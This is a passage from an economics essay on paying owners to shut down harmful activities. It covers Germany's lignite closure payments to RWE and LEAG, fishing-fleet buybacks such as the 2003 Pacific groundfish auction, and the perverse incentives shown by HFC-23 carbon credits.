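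RWE's political strength may explain the gap. North Rhine-Westphalia, where RWE has its mines, supported the company and told the European Commission that it would certainly be able to bring a constitutional challenge. Or the government may have paid more than it had to. The review could not show which explanation is right, because it did not examine the minimum the operators would have accepted.

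Critics also objected that polluters should pay for their own pollution. The European Commission replied that the payment covered only the costs caused by early closure. The Commission thereby accepted that the operators were entitled to keep running their stations until they became unprofitable, although it had just found that the state could close the stations without paying.

### LEAG's fixed and conditional payments

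LEAG's case was harder because its first units close only in 2028, too far ahead to estimate from market prices what the units would have earned. Germany therefore changed its promise from €1.75 billion to "up to" €1.75 billion. The Commission approved the measure in November 2025, in an announcement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*.

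The fixed part covers costs that early closure causes regardless of prices: support for employees, extra work on the mines, and interest that LEAG loses on its savings for restoring them. According to Table.Media's *EU Commission makes Leag compensation partly conditional* (2024), the economy minister, Robert Habeck, and LEAG's chief executive put this part at €1.2 billion in June 2024, half for the mines and half for employees. On those figures, up to €550 million remained conditional.

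The November 2025 contract pays the fixed part through five instalments of €91.5 million, from 2025 to 2029, and a refund of extra deposits that LEAG had to make. The money goes to two special-purpose companies, one in Brandenburg and one in Saxony, which hold savings for restoring the mines. LEAG can withdraw money only with the mining authority's approval, and in most cases must leave enough to cover the remaining work plus 10 per cent. This protects the two states against having to pay to restore the land if LEAG fails.

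The conditional part pays for forgone profit, which the federal network regulator will calculate unit by unit after closure. In simplified form, the payment for one year is

*payment* = (*power price* + *side income* − *fuel* − *allowances* − *avoidable fixed costs*) × *output*

- The power price is the average futures price for that year, adjusted for the fact that a station runs more in expensive hours.
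- Side income comes from selling heat, gypsum and balancing services for the grid.
- Fuel costs €1.97 for each megawatt-hour of heat in the lignite, before inflation.
- Avoidable fixed costs are €30.80 per megawatt-hour of electricity for older units and €22.55 for newer ones. They include the station and the mine, and rise in the last three years counted.
- Output depends on the unit's capacity and on how many hours it could have run at a profit.

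If allowances cost €80 a tonne, an older unit with 35 per cent efficiency would need a power price of about €128 to earn anything under the formula, and a newer one with 42 per cent efficiency about €104. Both figures ignore inflation, side income and smaller costs. The average price in 2021 was below both, so the government would have paid nothing for that year. At the 2022 average, it would have paid for both kinds of unit, up to the annual limit.

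The formula applies for up to five years after each closure, but not beyond 2042. It stops applying to a unit after two consecutive years without a profit. If LEAG closes a unit before its legal closure date, it normally gets nothing for that unit under the formula. This prevents the company from collecting compensation for a unit it shut because the unit was losing money. A separate calculation in 2031 covers lignite dust and briquettes.

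This is a better way to pay for an uncertain loss than a flat sum, since the government pays more only if the closure costs more. But the fixed part, which is most of the total on the 2024 figures, does not depend on whether LEAG's stations would have survived without the law. If the carbon price would have shut them by 2035 anyway, LEAG would have faced much of the extra spending on employees and mines without public money. In *Entschädigungen für Kraftwerksstilllegungen nach KVBG*, a legal opinion for the environmental group ClientEarth, Ziehm similarly calls the payments state help for operators to meet duties that mining law already imposed on them.

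### Were the operators overpaid?

The most detailed independent estimate, by Matthes and colleagues, came before parliament passed the law. They proposed a rule for calculating the payment for each unit. Under terms they called generous, the operator would receive up to three years of forgone margin at futures prices, its staff costs if the money went to the employees, and proven costs of replanning the mines.

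Under this rule, LEAG's €1.75 billion payment was about €1 billion too high. Whether RWE's €2.6 billion was too high depended on the cost of replanning its mines, which outsiders could not check. If replanning cost €1 billion, RWE's payment was about €0.9 billion too high. If it cost €2 billion, a payment of €2.66 billion would have been justified.

The low estimates reflected the market in mid-2020. Older lignite units no longer earned enough to cover the fixed costs of their mines, and they covered only part of their own fixed costs. Futures prices up to 2026 implied a slight improvement at best, and Matthes and colleagues expected rising allowance prices to reduce the justified payments further. Electricity prices then rose much faster than allowance prices. Germany calculated in 2022 that a rule based on futures prices might have paid RWE at least as much as the flat sum.

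That doesn't make the flat sum a good decision. In 2020 nobody knew that prices would rise sevenfold, and if they had stayed low, RWE would have received the same €2.6 billion for stations that were losing money. Matthes and colleagues had objected to fixing a sum in advance in such a volatile market. The formula LEAG accepted five years later follows the principle they had proposed, but counts five years instead of three. Their estimate for LEAG has also held up better, because even the €1.2 billion announced as certain in 2024 is well above the roughly €750 million they would have allowed.

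### RWE closes eight years earlier

On 4 October 2022, during the energy crisis, RWE agreed to close its three newest and most efficient units by March 2030 instead of at the end of 2038. In exchange, two older units that were due to close at the end of 2022 could run until March 2024. The payment stayed at €2.6 billion.

Germany argued that income from the extra 15 months helped offset RWE's losses after 2030. At their 2019 output of 4.9 million megawatt-hours a year, the two units would earn RWE about €60 million over the 15 months for each €10 of margin per megawatt-hour. RWE also gets its money sooner, in ten instalments instead of fifteen. The headline sum didn't change, but at the 7.5 per cent rate the new schedule was worth about €225 million more to RWE at the end of 2023 than the old one, so the deal still had a cost for taxpayers.

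Even so, RWE gave up more than eight years of operating 3 GW of capacity for fairly little, probably because it no longer expected those years to be very profitable, as rising allowance prices and more renewable power reduced the income from lignite. If so, the first calculation, which relied heavily on profits after 2030, greatly overstated them. The closure date is also not entirely firm, because the government kept the option of holding the three units in reserve until the end of 2033, which could mean a further payment.

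LEAG has made no such deal. Clean Energy Wire reports that western Germany now expects to stop burning coal by 2030, while LEAG's last units will run until 2038.

### Emissions and allowances

RWE's lignite stations emitted about 67 million tonnes of CO2 in 2018 and 52 million in 2019. This fall came before the closure law and any payment, so it cannot be credited to the phase-out. Germany estimated that closing the units in its revised calculation would avoid 51 million tonnes. It called this a considerable underestimate of the total effect because it left out the units that close later. The three units that will close in 2030 emitted 18.6 million tonnes in 2019. Closing them in 2030 instead of at the end of 2038 would save about 160 million tonnes if they would otherwise have kept emitting at that rate. They would almost certainly have run less, so the true saving is smaller.

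All these figures cover only emissions from the closed stations. The EU limits total emissions by issuing a fixed number of allowances, and a closed station no longer needs any. If a lignite station that emits 5 million tonnes a year closes and gas-fired stations emit 2 million tonnes to replace its electricity, 3 million allowances are freed. If other companies buy and use them, EU emissions do not fall, which is leakage within a single market.

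The closure law therefore provides for Germany to cancel allowances equal to the extra reduction, minus the emissions of replacement stations and the allowances removed by the EU's Market Stability Reserve. This reserve automatically takes some surplus allowances off the market. In the example, if it removed 1 million allowances, Germany would have to cancel 2 million.

In addition to paying RWE €2.6 billion, the government loses revenue by cancelling allowances it could have sold. At the 2022 average price of €81, allowances for 51 million tonnes were worth about €4.1 billion. The actual loss should be lower, because the reserve and the replacement stations reduce the number of allowances Germany has to cancel.

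Germany declined to calculate a cost per tonne for RWE's closures, partly because its estimate did not account for this effect on other emitters. Both the forgone profit and the number of allowances to cancel depend on how long the stations would have kept running without the law. Germany justified the payment by claiming that RWE would have earned profits until the end of 2026. If so, the stations would also have emitted CO2 until then, and Germany should cancel allowances on the same assumption.

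## Buying boats and permits: fishing fleets

An authority that pays some boat owners to leave a fishery also has to control the owners who stay and the newcomers who would like to replace the boats it bought, because other boats can take the fish that the retired boats would have caught. By contrast, when RWE closes a lignite station, the coal stays in the ground because RWE owns the mine next to it.

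### Why an open fishery fills with boats

Anyone with a boat can join an open fishery. Suppose running a boat costs $100,000 a year, including a normal income for its owner, and each boat's landings are worth $300,000 a year minus $2,000 for every boat in the fishery.

| Boats | Landings per boat ($) | Total landings ($ million) | Total cost ($ million) | Total profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
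| 50 | 200,000 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 75 | 150,000 | 11.25 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With 50 boats, total profit is as high as it can be. A 51st boat would land fish worth $198,000 and cost $100,000 to run, leaving its owner a profit of $98,000. But it would reduce the catch of each of the other 50 boats by $2,000, or $100,000 in all. Total landings would therefore rise by only $98,000, less than the new boat's running cost. The new owner would gain even though the fishery as a whole would lose, so boats keep arriving until there are 100 and nobody makes a profit.

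*Commercial Fishing* (Read and Buck, 1997), a report for the US Congress, describes a similar course of events in American fisheries. A 1976 law was meant to expand the domestic fleet and displace foreign boats within 200 miles of the coast. By 1993 employment on American fishing boats had risen by 60 per cent and landings by 50 per cent. By 1995 the government classed 56 of 201 fish stocks as overused, including almost all the more valuable species.

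Capping the total catch does not solve the problem. If the season closes once the fleet has caught a fixed amount, the fastest boats get most of the fish, and each owner has a reason to buy a bigger engine. Fisheries economists call this the race to fish.

In the example, halving the fleet from 100 boats to 50 would leave total landings unchanged and create $5 million of profit a year. Owners who make no profit should not need much money to leave, and those who stay could afford to pay them. However, a newcomer who could make no profit before the buyout could make $98,000 after it.

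### What the money buys

Where an authority limits entry, a boat needs a permit to fish. The authority can buy the permit, the boat or both. The permit alone is usually cheapest, but its former owner keeps the boat and can take it to another fishery. If the authority buys the boat and leaves the owner a permit that can be transferred, the owner can put the permit on another boat, possibly a better one. Buying both closes these two routes at a higher price. (Authorities have occasionally bought only fishing gear, as in Florida's ban on entangling nets in 1994.)

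Many boats hold permits for several fisheries. Suppose a trawler also has a crab permit. If the authority buys only the trawling permit, the owner may spend more of the year catching crab, which harms the other crab fishers, who had no say in the scheme. The authority can avoid this by buying every permit on the boat, but then it also has to pay for what the boat earns from crab.

A government that buys fishing boats also has to decide what to do with them. If it keeps them, it must pay to maintain them, and some sink. If it sells them abroad, it may pass the overfishing on to another country. British Columbia sold boats from its salmon buyout to help pay for the scheme, but, as Squires and colleagues point out, the benefit depends on what the buyers did with them. Requiring owners to scrap their boats prevents the boats from being used to fish again, but it should also raise the price the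 government pays, because the owners lose the resale value.

### Prices, bids and who sells

Some authorities have set the price themselves. In Washington State, two independent appraisers valued each salmon boat. British Columbia also relied on an appraiser in 1972, and bought boats in the order owners applied. France offered premiums that were generally above second-hand prices, and later adjusted them when the gap became too wide.

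Most authorities now hold reverse auctions. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* reviews a model in which an owner's bid equals the boat's expected future earnings plus the cost of scrapping it, minus its salvage value. Suppose an old boat will clear $40,000 a year for five more years, costs $30,000 to scrap and contains $10,000 of usable parts. Ignoring interest, its owner should ask for $220,000. The owner of a newer boat that will clear $150,000 a year for 15 years should ask for more than $2.2 million.

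Owners sell their old boats first. If a boat had five years of fishing left, the authority has bought only those five years, not a permanent cut in fishing. Read and Buck found that, for this reason, most buyback schemes reduced fishing capacity only modestly.

Scoring bids per tonne makes this worse, because it favours idle boats. Suppose two boats each measure 100 tonnes. One lands $20,000 of fish a year, and its owner asks for $100,000. The other lands $400,000 a year, and its owner asks for $400,000. The idle boat wins, although spending $400,000 on four boats like it would remove $80,000 of yearly landings, a fifth of what buying the busy boat would remove.

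New England's first scheme bought permits, and the boats attached to them were much smaller and less powerful than those in the later boat buyout. To qualify for the boat buyout, an owner had to show that at least 65 per cent of the boat's fishing revenue had come from groundfish in three of four earlier years.

Even a good scoring rule relies on owners wanting to sell. Australia's northern prawn fishery instead used a compulsory system called fractional licensing. Suppose 100 boats each hold the 100 units they need to fish. The authority cuts every holding to 70 units but still requires 100. Thirty owners sell their units and leave, and each of the 70 who stay buys 30 units. The fleet shrinks by 30 per cent, the remaining owners pay for it, and the authority never has to estimate what a boat is worth. But owners who want to carry on as before cannot do so without buying more units.

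Under either method, the money normally goes to the owner of the boat or permit. Crew members lose their jobs and usually get nothing. Italy is an exception. Its first buyout of clam dredgers paid €130,000 for each boat and €6,500 to each crew member who gave up dredging. In its buyout of swordfish driftnets, crew could claim a retirement allowance if they left fishing, or support for a smaller change of livelihood if they moved to other gear or another industry.

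### The Pacific groundfish buyout

The best-documented buyout is the 2003 auction for groundfish trawlers off the American Pacific coast. Groundfish there include more than 90 species, such as sole, sablefish and rockfish. The American trawling fleet tripled between 1976 and 1979, and by the mid-1980s landings of some important rockfish had fallen by more than 60 per cent. Managers restricted the number of permits in 1994, but overfishing continued, and the government declared the fishery a disaster in 2000.

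The auction took less than five months. The government invited bids on 18 July 2003 and closed the bidding on 29 August. It scored each bid using the boat's average revenue in its three best years between 1998 and 2001, so nobody could improve a score by fishing harder that summer. By the time of the referendum in October, the remaining owners knew how many competitors would leave and how much of the catch those boats had taken. By 4 December the 91 successful bidders had withdrawn their boats, which could never fish commercially again.

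The scoring rule seems to have worked. The 91 boats were about a third of the active trawlers but had earned 40 per cent of the trawlers' revenue in 2002.

*Pacific Coast Groundfish Buyback Program*, by the federal fisheries agency NOAA Fisheries, gives the price as $45,662,471 for the boats and 239 permits, or about $500,000 per boat. Congress provided $10 million, and the government lent the industry the other $35.7 million for 30 years at 6.97 per cent interest. Because the boats sold also held crab and shrimp permits, the owners who remained in those fisheries had to repay part of the loan. The amounts in this table come from NOAA Fisheries' *Pacific Coast Groundfish Buyback Program Sub-loan Balances* (2023).

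| Fishery | Loan ($ million) | First fee, % of landings value | Loan repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundfish trawl | 28.4 | 5 | $9.8 million still owed in March 2023 |
| Dungeness crab: California, Oregon, Washington | 4.1 | 1.24, 0.55, 0.16 | 2012, 2015, 2017 |
| Pink shrimp: California, Oregon, Washington | 3.2 | 5, 3.75, 1.5 | 2016, 2012, 2013 |

The fish buyer deducts the fee from what it pays the boat and sends the fee to the government. Repaying the whole loan evenly over 30 years would take $2.87 million a year, or about $86 million in total. Groundfish landings would have to be worth about $46 million a year for a 5 per cent fee to cover the groundfish part of the repayments. In the early years the fees did not cover the full repayments.

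The government charged interest on the groundfish industry's loan from March 2004 but did not set up a way to pay until September 2005. Saving Seafood (2020), a trade news service, reported that the delay added $3.8 million to the debt. In August 2020 the agency reduced the principal by $5.9 million under an act of Congress, bringing the public contribution to nearly $16 million. The groundfish fee has since fallen to 2.25 per cent. Taxpayers still bear some of the risk of an industry loan, because a future Congress can forgive part of it.

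### What the fleet got for its money

In the year of the buyout, managers also set a *control date*, announcing that a future system of catch shares would count only catches up to 2003. Catch shares divide the year's permitted catch among permit holders, who may trade their shares. Because of the control date, an owner could not gain a larger share by catching more after the buyout.

When the system began in 2011, it distributed most shares according to catches between 1994 and 2003, leaving out the boats sold in the buyback. Those boats had landed 43 per cent of the petrale sole. A remaining owner who had caught 1 per cent of the whole fleet's petrale therefore received about 1.75 per cent of the new petrale quota. *Can vessel buybacks pay off* (2017), by Holland, Steiner and Warlick, examines whether this extra quota was worth the cost of the loan.

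The extra quota had value only if the fleet used it. The retired boats had accounted for 41 per cent of past Dover sole catches, but from 2011 to 2014 the fleet caught only 31 per cent of its Dover sole quota, so the extra quota allowed no extra fishing. The fleet needed the extra quota in at least one of those years for only four stocks: petrale sole, Pacific whiting, and northern and southern sablefish.

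Holland and colleagues valued the quota in two ways. First, they credited the buyout with the retired boats' share of net revenue from the fisheries that depended on these stocks, using cost data that every boat in the programme had to report. Second, they used the market price of a one-year right to catch each species. They compared both values with the fees owners had paid and the yearly cost of repaying the loan. The gains probably exceeded the cost after 2011, though not in every year before.

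The three researchers worked for the agency that ran the buyout, but the study's main limitation is that they did not estimate what the fleet would have earned without it. Part of the profit they counted came from the catch shares, which ended the race to fish, and the old fleet might have earned that part under catch shares too.

They also found that the people who paid were not always those who benefited. Suppose two trawlers each land $1 million of fish a year and make a profit of $200,000. One catches petrale sole, where 43 per cent of the quota came from retired boats, and gains about $86,000. The other catches whiting, where under 6 per cent of the quota came from retired boats, and gains about $11,000. Each pays a fee of $50,000 at the original rate.

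Strabo and colleagues separated the effect of the buyout from that of the catch shares by studying the years up to 2010. The retired boats' share of groundfish revenue had varied widely between ports. It was 61 per cent in Eureka, California, and 15 per cent in San Francisco. If the buyout helped the boats that remained, those in Eureka should have gained more. The researchers used landings records from 1994 to 2010 to compare 70 trawlers that had fished for groundfish every year.

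For each percentage point of a port's revenue that left, the remaining trawlers' total revenue rose by 1.4 per cent, or about 47 per cent at the average reduction of 27.7 per cent. The boats caught more groundfish on each trip, including more of the cheaper species, but did not make noticeably more trips. After fees and running costs, the average trawler gained or lost the following amounts.

| Share of the port's groundfish revenue that retired | Net gain per trawler, 2004–2010 ($) |
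|---|---|
| Over 40% | 596,000 |
| 20–40% | 299,000 |
| 10–20% | 432,000 |
| Under 10% | −10,000 |

The gains stayed local because few boats moved. Only 11 of the 70 trawlers changed their main port after the buyout. Boats using fixed gear, such as pots and hooks, showed no gain, since they mostly fish elsewhere. Some of them have also had to pay the fee under the catch share programme.

The 70 trawlers gained a total of $23.9 million after costs and fees. Strabo and colleagues put the benefit at $4.66 for each dollar of fees, but this overstates the return, because the government collected no fees at first and then too little to repay the loan on schedule. Dividing the yearly gain before fees, about $4.4 million, by the $2.87 million needed each year to repay the whole loan gives a fairer ratio of 1.52. If the industry had also repaid the $10 million from Congress, the ratio would have been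 1.19. These ratios understate the return in one respect, because they charge the entire loan to 70 boats that share it with others.

In the ports that lost the most boats, trawlers' revenue had already been falling before 2003, relative to that of trawlers elsewhere. The study understates the buyout's benefit if that decline would otherwise have continued, and overstates it if those ports would have recovered anyway. The researchers repeated the analysis for Dungeness crab, where the retired boats had been important in different ports, and found similar gains, which makes it less likely that the first result was a coincidence.

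Other American fleets have borrowed to buy out competitors. After a 1998 law, the government paid $90 million for nine large factory boats in Alaska's pollock fishery, $75 million of it through an industry loan. The inshore part of the fishery finished repaying the loan in February 2020, along with $72 million in interest, according to NOAA Fisheries' *American Fisheries Act Pollock Buyback Program*. An Alaskan crab fleet borrowed the full $97 million cost of retiring 25 boats in 2005.

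Holland and colleagues note that every industry-funded buyout in America was followed by a system of catch shares or cooperatives. Owners are more willing to borrow for 30 years if they expect to keep the fish that the departing boats leave behind. So these buyouts may have succeeded because only fleets with good prospects agreed to pay, and a similar loan might do much worse elsewhere.

### How capacity comes back

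In 2012 the remaining owners in one Alaskan fishery borrowed $2.7 million to buy a single permit that nobody was using. NOAA Fisheries reports that all 32 votes cast were in favour. Buying an unused permit doesn't reduce the current catch, but it prevents someone from using the permit if fishing becomes more profitable.

In New England, some owners undermined the buyout by selling their boats to the government, buying idle permits and returning to the same fishery. An owner who received $500,000 for a working boat and permit could buy an idle permit for much less and still have money for another boat. The GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, warned in *Commercial Fisheries* (2001) that sellers could return this way unless the scheme prevented it. It added that buyouts do not remove the incentive to race for fish, and that the government had done little to check whether recent schemes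 had worked.

Buying idle permits first is cheap but does not reduce fishing at the time. Buying working boats first reduces fishing immediately but raises the value of the remaining idle permits. An authority can also cancel idle permits, if the law allows, or bar sellers from buying back into the fishery.

Owners who stay can also make their boats more powerful, which Read and Buck call capital stuffing. In the earlier example, 50 boats remain and each owner clears $100,000. Suppose that for another $60,000 a year an owner can fit an engine and electronics that double what the boat can catch. If only one owner upgrades, that boat lands about $396,000 and clears about $236,000. If all 50 upgrade, they fish like 100 of the old boats, and each lands $200,000 but clears only $40,000. The buyout has then raised total profit from nothing to $2 million instead of $5 million, and the pressure on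 the fish is the same as before the buyout.

Rules against adding fishing power have to cover every way of adding it, and usually miss some. In Italy's Adriatic trawl buyout, the government allowed a new trawler only if the owner scrapped one at least 20 per cent larger. Squires and colleagues report that the average tonnage per boat fell but engine power changed less, because the rule counted only tonnage. European Union programmes had a more basic problem, because they tried to reduce the fishing capacity of national fleets while modernising them, and a modern boat catches more. Owners may also keep or build boats because they hope for another buyout.

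Catch shares reduce the incentive to buy a faster boat, because an owner entitled to 2 per cent of the catch gets no more fish that way and can earn more by fishing cheaply. On the Pacific coast, the buyout's gains lasted at least until 2010, although no one yet held a share. Strabo and colleagues attribute this mainly to the control date and the promise of shares. If they are right, the announcement protected those gains for seven years at almost no cost to the government.

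### Fisheries that several states share

All of these remedies depend on an authority that can decide who fishes. No single government has that authority over fish that cross borders or live on the high seas. Suppose the fishery with 100 boats is split evenly between two countries, and the first pays 25 of its owners to leave. Because the remaining 75 boats each clear $50,000, owners in the second country add boats until there are 100 again. The new boats fully offset the reduction the first country paid for, a case of complete leakage.

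Italy's buyout of swordfish driftnets in the Mediterranean compensated Italian fishers, including some crew, but did little to reduce fishing pressure on the swordfish. Squires, Joseph and Groves report in *Buybacks in transnational fisheries* that it allowed other nations fishing the same swordfish to expand.

Japan has had more success with tuna. The owners of its longliners, which catch tuna on long lines of baited hooks, had already reduced their fleet in the early 1980s. Those who stayed compensated the owners of 169 withdrawn boats, with government loans covering 80 per cent of the cost. The scheme allowed compulsory withdrawals if too few owners volunteered, much as Germany's hard-coal auctions are backed by closure by law, but Japan never had to use that power.

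Since fleets from other countries catch the same tuna, a later buyout had to include them. Japan carried it out with the Organization for the Promotion of Responsible Tuna Fisheries, which aimed to cut the number of large longliners by 20 per cent. Most of the best tuna for sashimi goes to Japan, and a longliner shut out of that market would struggle to make a profit. Japan could therefore put pressure on boats it could not regulate, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade limits put pressure on countries outside the treaty.

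Some fleets outside the scheme expanded and cancelled part of the gain. Squires and colleagues judge the longline buyout more successful than the Italian one, and believe wider participation would have improved it further. They do not estimate how many boats would have been fishing without the buyout, so the comparison rests mainly on their judgement.

A wider tuna agreement would have to include countries that have few boats today. In the western and central Pacific, more than 70 per cent of the tuna catch comes from the waters of coastal states, and many of those states would like fleets of their own. They control access to their waters and have no reason to accept a limit that prevents them from building fleets. Squires and colleagues suggest letting coastal states expand their fleets while distant fleets shrink, or giving them permits and then buying back the ones they do not use. Under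 the second option, existing boat owners would make a side payment to a state for not building a fleet.

States also disagree about whether a place in a limited fishery belongs to the boat or to the government. The commission that manages tuna in the eastern Pacific keeps a register of permitted boats, and a listed boat can in principle switch to another country's flag and keep its place. Some governments object because they regard the place as theirs. Squires and colleagues favour attaching it to the boat, so that fishing can shift to whoever does it most cheaply. But a government that loses a place whenever an owner changes flag has less reason to join the register, and it has a customary legal right to fish on the high seas without joining.

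## Two objections: payment encourages the activity and rewards its owners

If people learn that the government will pay them to stop doing something, more of them may start. For example, a fisher who expects another buyout may build a boat that fishing alone would not pay for. Other critics call the payments unfair because the money goes to people who have already profited from causing harm.

### Investing in expectation of payment

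Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) that the risk of a new law resembles other business risks, and that markets usually handle it better than government relief does. He later illustrated the point with floods in *Transition Policy* (2003). Owners on a flood plain may lose their buildings, so they build less there than on dry ground. If the government repays flood losses, they ignore the danger and build too much. Similarly, firms should make less of a product that may turn out to be dangerous, and the fear of a ban without compensation gives them a reason to do so.

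*The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) reached a similar result for land the government might take. If the owner's building plans don't affect the government's decision, paying the owner nothing is efficient, unlike paying in full.

Suppose a firm can build a small plant for €5 million that would earn €10 million, or a large one for €10 million that would earn €17 million. There is a 40 per cent chance that the government bans the product after the plant opens but before it earns anything. The table shows the firm's average profit.

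| Payment if the ban comes | Small plant | Large plant | The firm builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0.2 | Small |
| A quarter of lost earnings | 2.0 | 1.9 | Small |
| Half of lost earnings | 3.0 | 3.6 | Large |
| All lost earnings | 5.0 | 7.0 | Large |
| A fixed 10, whichever plant it built | 5.0 | 4.2 | Small |

The larger plant costs 5 more and adds only 4.2 to average earnings, so it is a bad investment even before counting any harm from the product. A firm that expects full compensation builds it anyway, and taxpayers pay 6.8 on average. A fixed payment does not have this effect. Miceli and Segerson (2007) explain in *Private Property, Public Use, and Just Compensation* that compensation distorts the choice when it grows with the amount invested.

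One reply is that owners need protection from risk. Kaplow answers that large companies already spread risk among many shareholders, and that others can buy insurance, whose premiums rise with the sum at stake. He also considers it circular to argue that owners relied on the old law, since they can reasonably expect compensation only where governments usually pay it. Germany's Constitutional Court largely avoided this problem by protecting the nuclear operators' reliance on specific government decisions rather than on the law staying the same.

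The case for paying nothing depends on the government banning the right things. If it bans harmless products, the fear of a ban discourages useful investment. Blume and colleagues also found that compensation may be necessary if officials count only what a decision costs their own budget, because without it they might close plants that are worth more than the damage the plants cause. Kaplow replies that officials don't receive the benefits of a ban either, and that owners with a lot to lose usually make their objections known.

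Paying nothing can also encourage overbuilding. Suppose the public would gain 12 from a ban on the product, and the government imposes the ban only if that gain exceeds what the plant earns. It would close the small plant but leave the large one open, so a firm that expects no compensation has good reason to build the large plant. Miceli and Segerson show that, in theory, a fixed payment equal to the value of a plant of the right size removes both incentives to overbuild.

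Fishing adds the problem that a boat may have little value outside its fishery. Suppose a new boat costs $500,000 and would earn $400,000 over its life, half of it in the first five years. Nobody would build it for that income alone. But if the authority buys it for $350,000 after five years, the boat brings in $550,000 in total. Building it pays on average if the chance of a buyout is above two-thirds. The authority then pays to remove a boat that was built only because its owner expected the payment, and that has been catching fish for five years.

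Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005), in *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries*, showed in a model that buyouts which fishers come to anticipate will generally harm both the fishery's economic performance and its fish stocks. This effect is much harder to measure in a real fleet, because nobody records why an owner bought a boat. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* suggests that buyouts also attract cautious investors who aren't counting on a sale, because buyouts limit how much anyone can lose.

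### Carbon credits for a waste gas

The best measurements come from factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant. The process also produces a waste gas, HFC-23, usually 1.5 to 4 kilograms for every 100 kilograms of refrigerant. HFC-23 is a very powerful greenhouse gas, but factories can burn it instead of releasing it.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, projects that cut emissions in developing countries could earn credits through the Clean Development Mechanism. Buyers in industrialised countries used the credits towards their own emission limits. Each tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of CO2. If a factory produced 30 kilograms of HFC-23 as waste with each tonne of refrigerant, burning the gas earned 351 credits, worth €3,510 at €10 a credit. If it ran the process more carefully and produced only 15 kilograms, it earned half as much. China took 65 per cent of the income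 from these credits, but a factory producing 30 kilograms would still have kept more than €1,200 per tonne of refrigerant.

*HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010), a briefing by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, put the profit from the credits at up to five times that from selling the refrigerant. Michael Wara, a Stanford legal scholar, calculated that in some years the companies made more than twice as much from credits as from the refrigerant, according to an environmental science textbook from Macmillan. A factory could therefore gain by making refrigerant that nobody needed, or by running its process badly.

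The officials who wrote the crediting rules had foreseen this. Only factories already operating in the early 2000s qualified. The rules limited each factory's credits according to its past output and counted no more than 3 kilograms of waste gas per 100 kilograms of refrigerant. Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, describes these as basic safeguards meant to establish a realistic baseline, the emissions to expect without the credits.

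*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider 2011) uses data from the registered projects to compare periods when factories could claim credits with periods when they could not. The factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in the periods without credits. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2010) found that several factories' yearly refrigerant output had been lower or more variable before the credits but then matched the amount eligible for them, so the limits had become production targets.

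The limits were weaker in Russia. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, studied factories there that earned credits under a separate Kyoto scheme for industrialised countries. Some destroyed HFC-23 and others SF6, a gas used to insulate electrical equipment. Once the projects could earn credits by producing more waste gas, all of them raised their output of it to unprecedented levels.

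These comparisons are convincing because the same factories changed their behaviour when the reward changed. The net effect on the climate is less certain. In developing countries, the rules gave no credit for some of the gas that factories destroyed, and this uncredited destruction may have offset much of the excess.

The overpayment is easier to establish. Wara estimated in *Nature* in 2007 that the credits would bring in about €4.7 billion by 2012, while destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. Marketplace's *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007) put the cost of fixing a factory at a couple of million dollars. Paying only the incremental cost, as the Multilateral Fund does, would have bought the same equipment for about a fiftieth of the price and left factories little reason to make extra gas. But the credits had an advantage for governments, because private buyers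 paid for them instead of treasuries.

The mechanism's board suspended the crediting rules in 2010 (Carbon Market Watch, 2011), and the European Union stopped accepting the credits in its own market in 2013. Since then, scientists have measured much more HFC-23 in the air than countries' reports would explain. The parties to the Montreal Protocol were still discussing this gap in November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Some factories may have stopped burning the gas once nobody paid them to, though the measurements the parties discussed do not establish that. Paying people to avoid a harm can create a further problem if they come to see avoiding it as a service.

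### Cut-off dates, single offers and partial payment

The simplest remedy is to pay only for what existed before a certain date. The Multilateral Fund does not pay to convert CFC-using factories built after 25 July 1995. A company that built one in 1996 knew that CFCs were being phased out and that the Fund would not pay for the conversion.

A cut-off date works best if it falls on or before the day people hear about it. When the parties agreed in September 2007 to end HCFC use sooner, the Fund set that month as the cut-off for HCFC factories. For HFCs, the parties agreed in October 2016 on a cut-off of January 2020 for most developing countries. That gave companies more than three years to build a factory that would still qualify. The late date was probably one of the concessions needed to reach agreement, since those countries wanted room for their industries to grow.

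A cutoff date for one payment also doesn't stop the prospect of later payments from encouraging the activity. The Multilateral Fund paid many companies to replace CFCs with HCFCs or HFCs, and it now pays to replace those too, so a company can reasonably guess that there will be another round.

Shavell (2008) gives another reason to treat old and new plants differently, based on the cost of complying twice. Suppose one filter removes 90 of a factory's 100 tonnes of pollution, and engineers then invent one that removes 95 for the same price. A new factory should install the better filter, but an old factory that already has the first one would pay full price to remove five more tonnes. So an exemption or payment for old plants can make sense even if their owners expected the rules to change.

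An authority can also announce that it will make only one offer, but everyone knows that if boats build up again, another buyout will look just as sensible as the first. Kaplow notes that people will stop believing a government's promise of no relief if it keeps providing relief. Catch shares reduce this problem, but Clark, Munro and colleagues, in *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative*, conclude that shares alone cannot be relied on to remove it, and suggest combining them with taxes. A tax on landings would make extra boats less profitable from the start.

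Partial payment weakens the incentive but does not remove it. In the example of the two plants, compensating a quarter of the lost earnings did not lead the firm to choose the larger plant, but compensating half did. Partial payment also makes it harder to buy consent, because owners will accept less than their full loss only when a closure law is already likely, which is when the government least needs their agreement.

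Delays and exemptions can have the same bad effects as money, and sometimes worse ones. Kaplow points out that if a government exempts existing producers from a ban, they continue to do harm and may profit because the ban keeps out new competitors. If it delays the ban for everyone, new firms can enter before the deadline. If it pays compensation instead, the activity at least stops immediately. So a government that has decided to cushion the losses often does better to pay.

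### Britain's payment to slave owners

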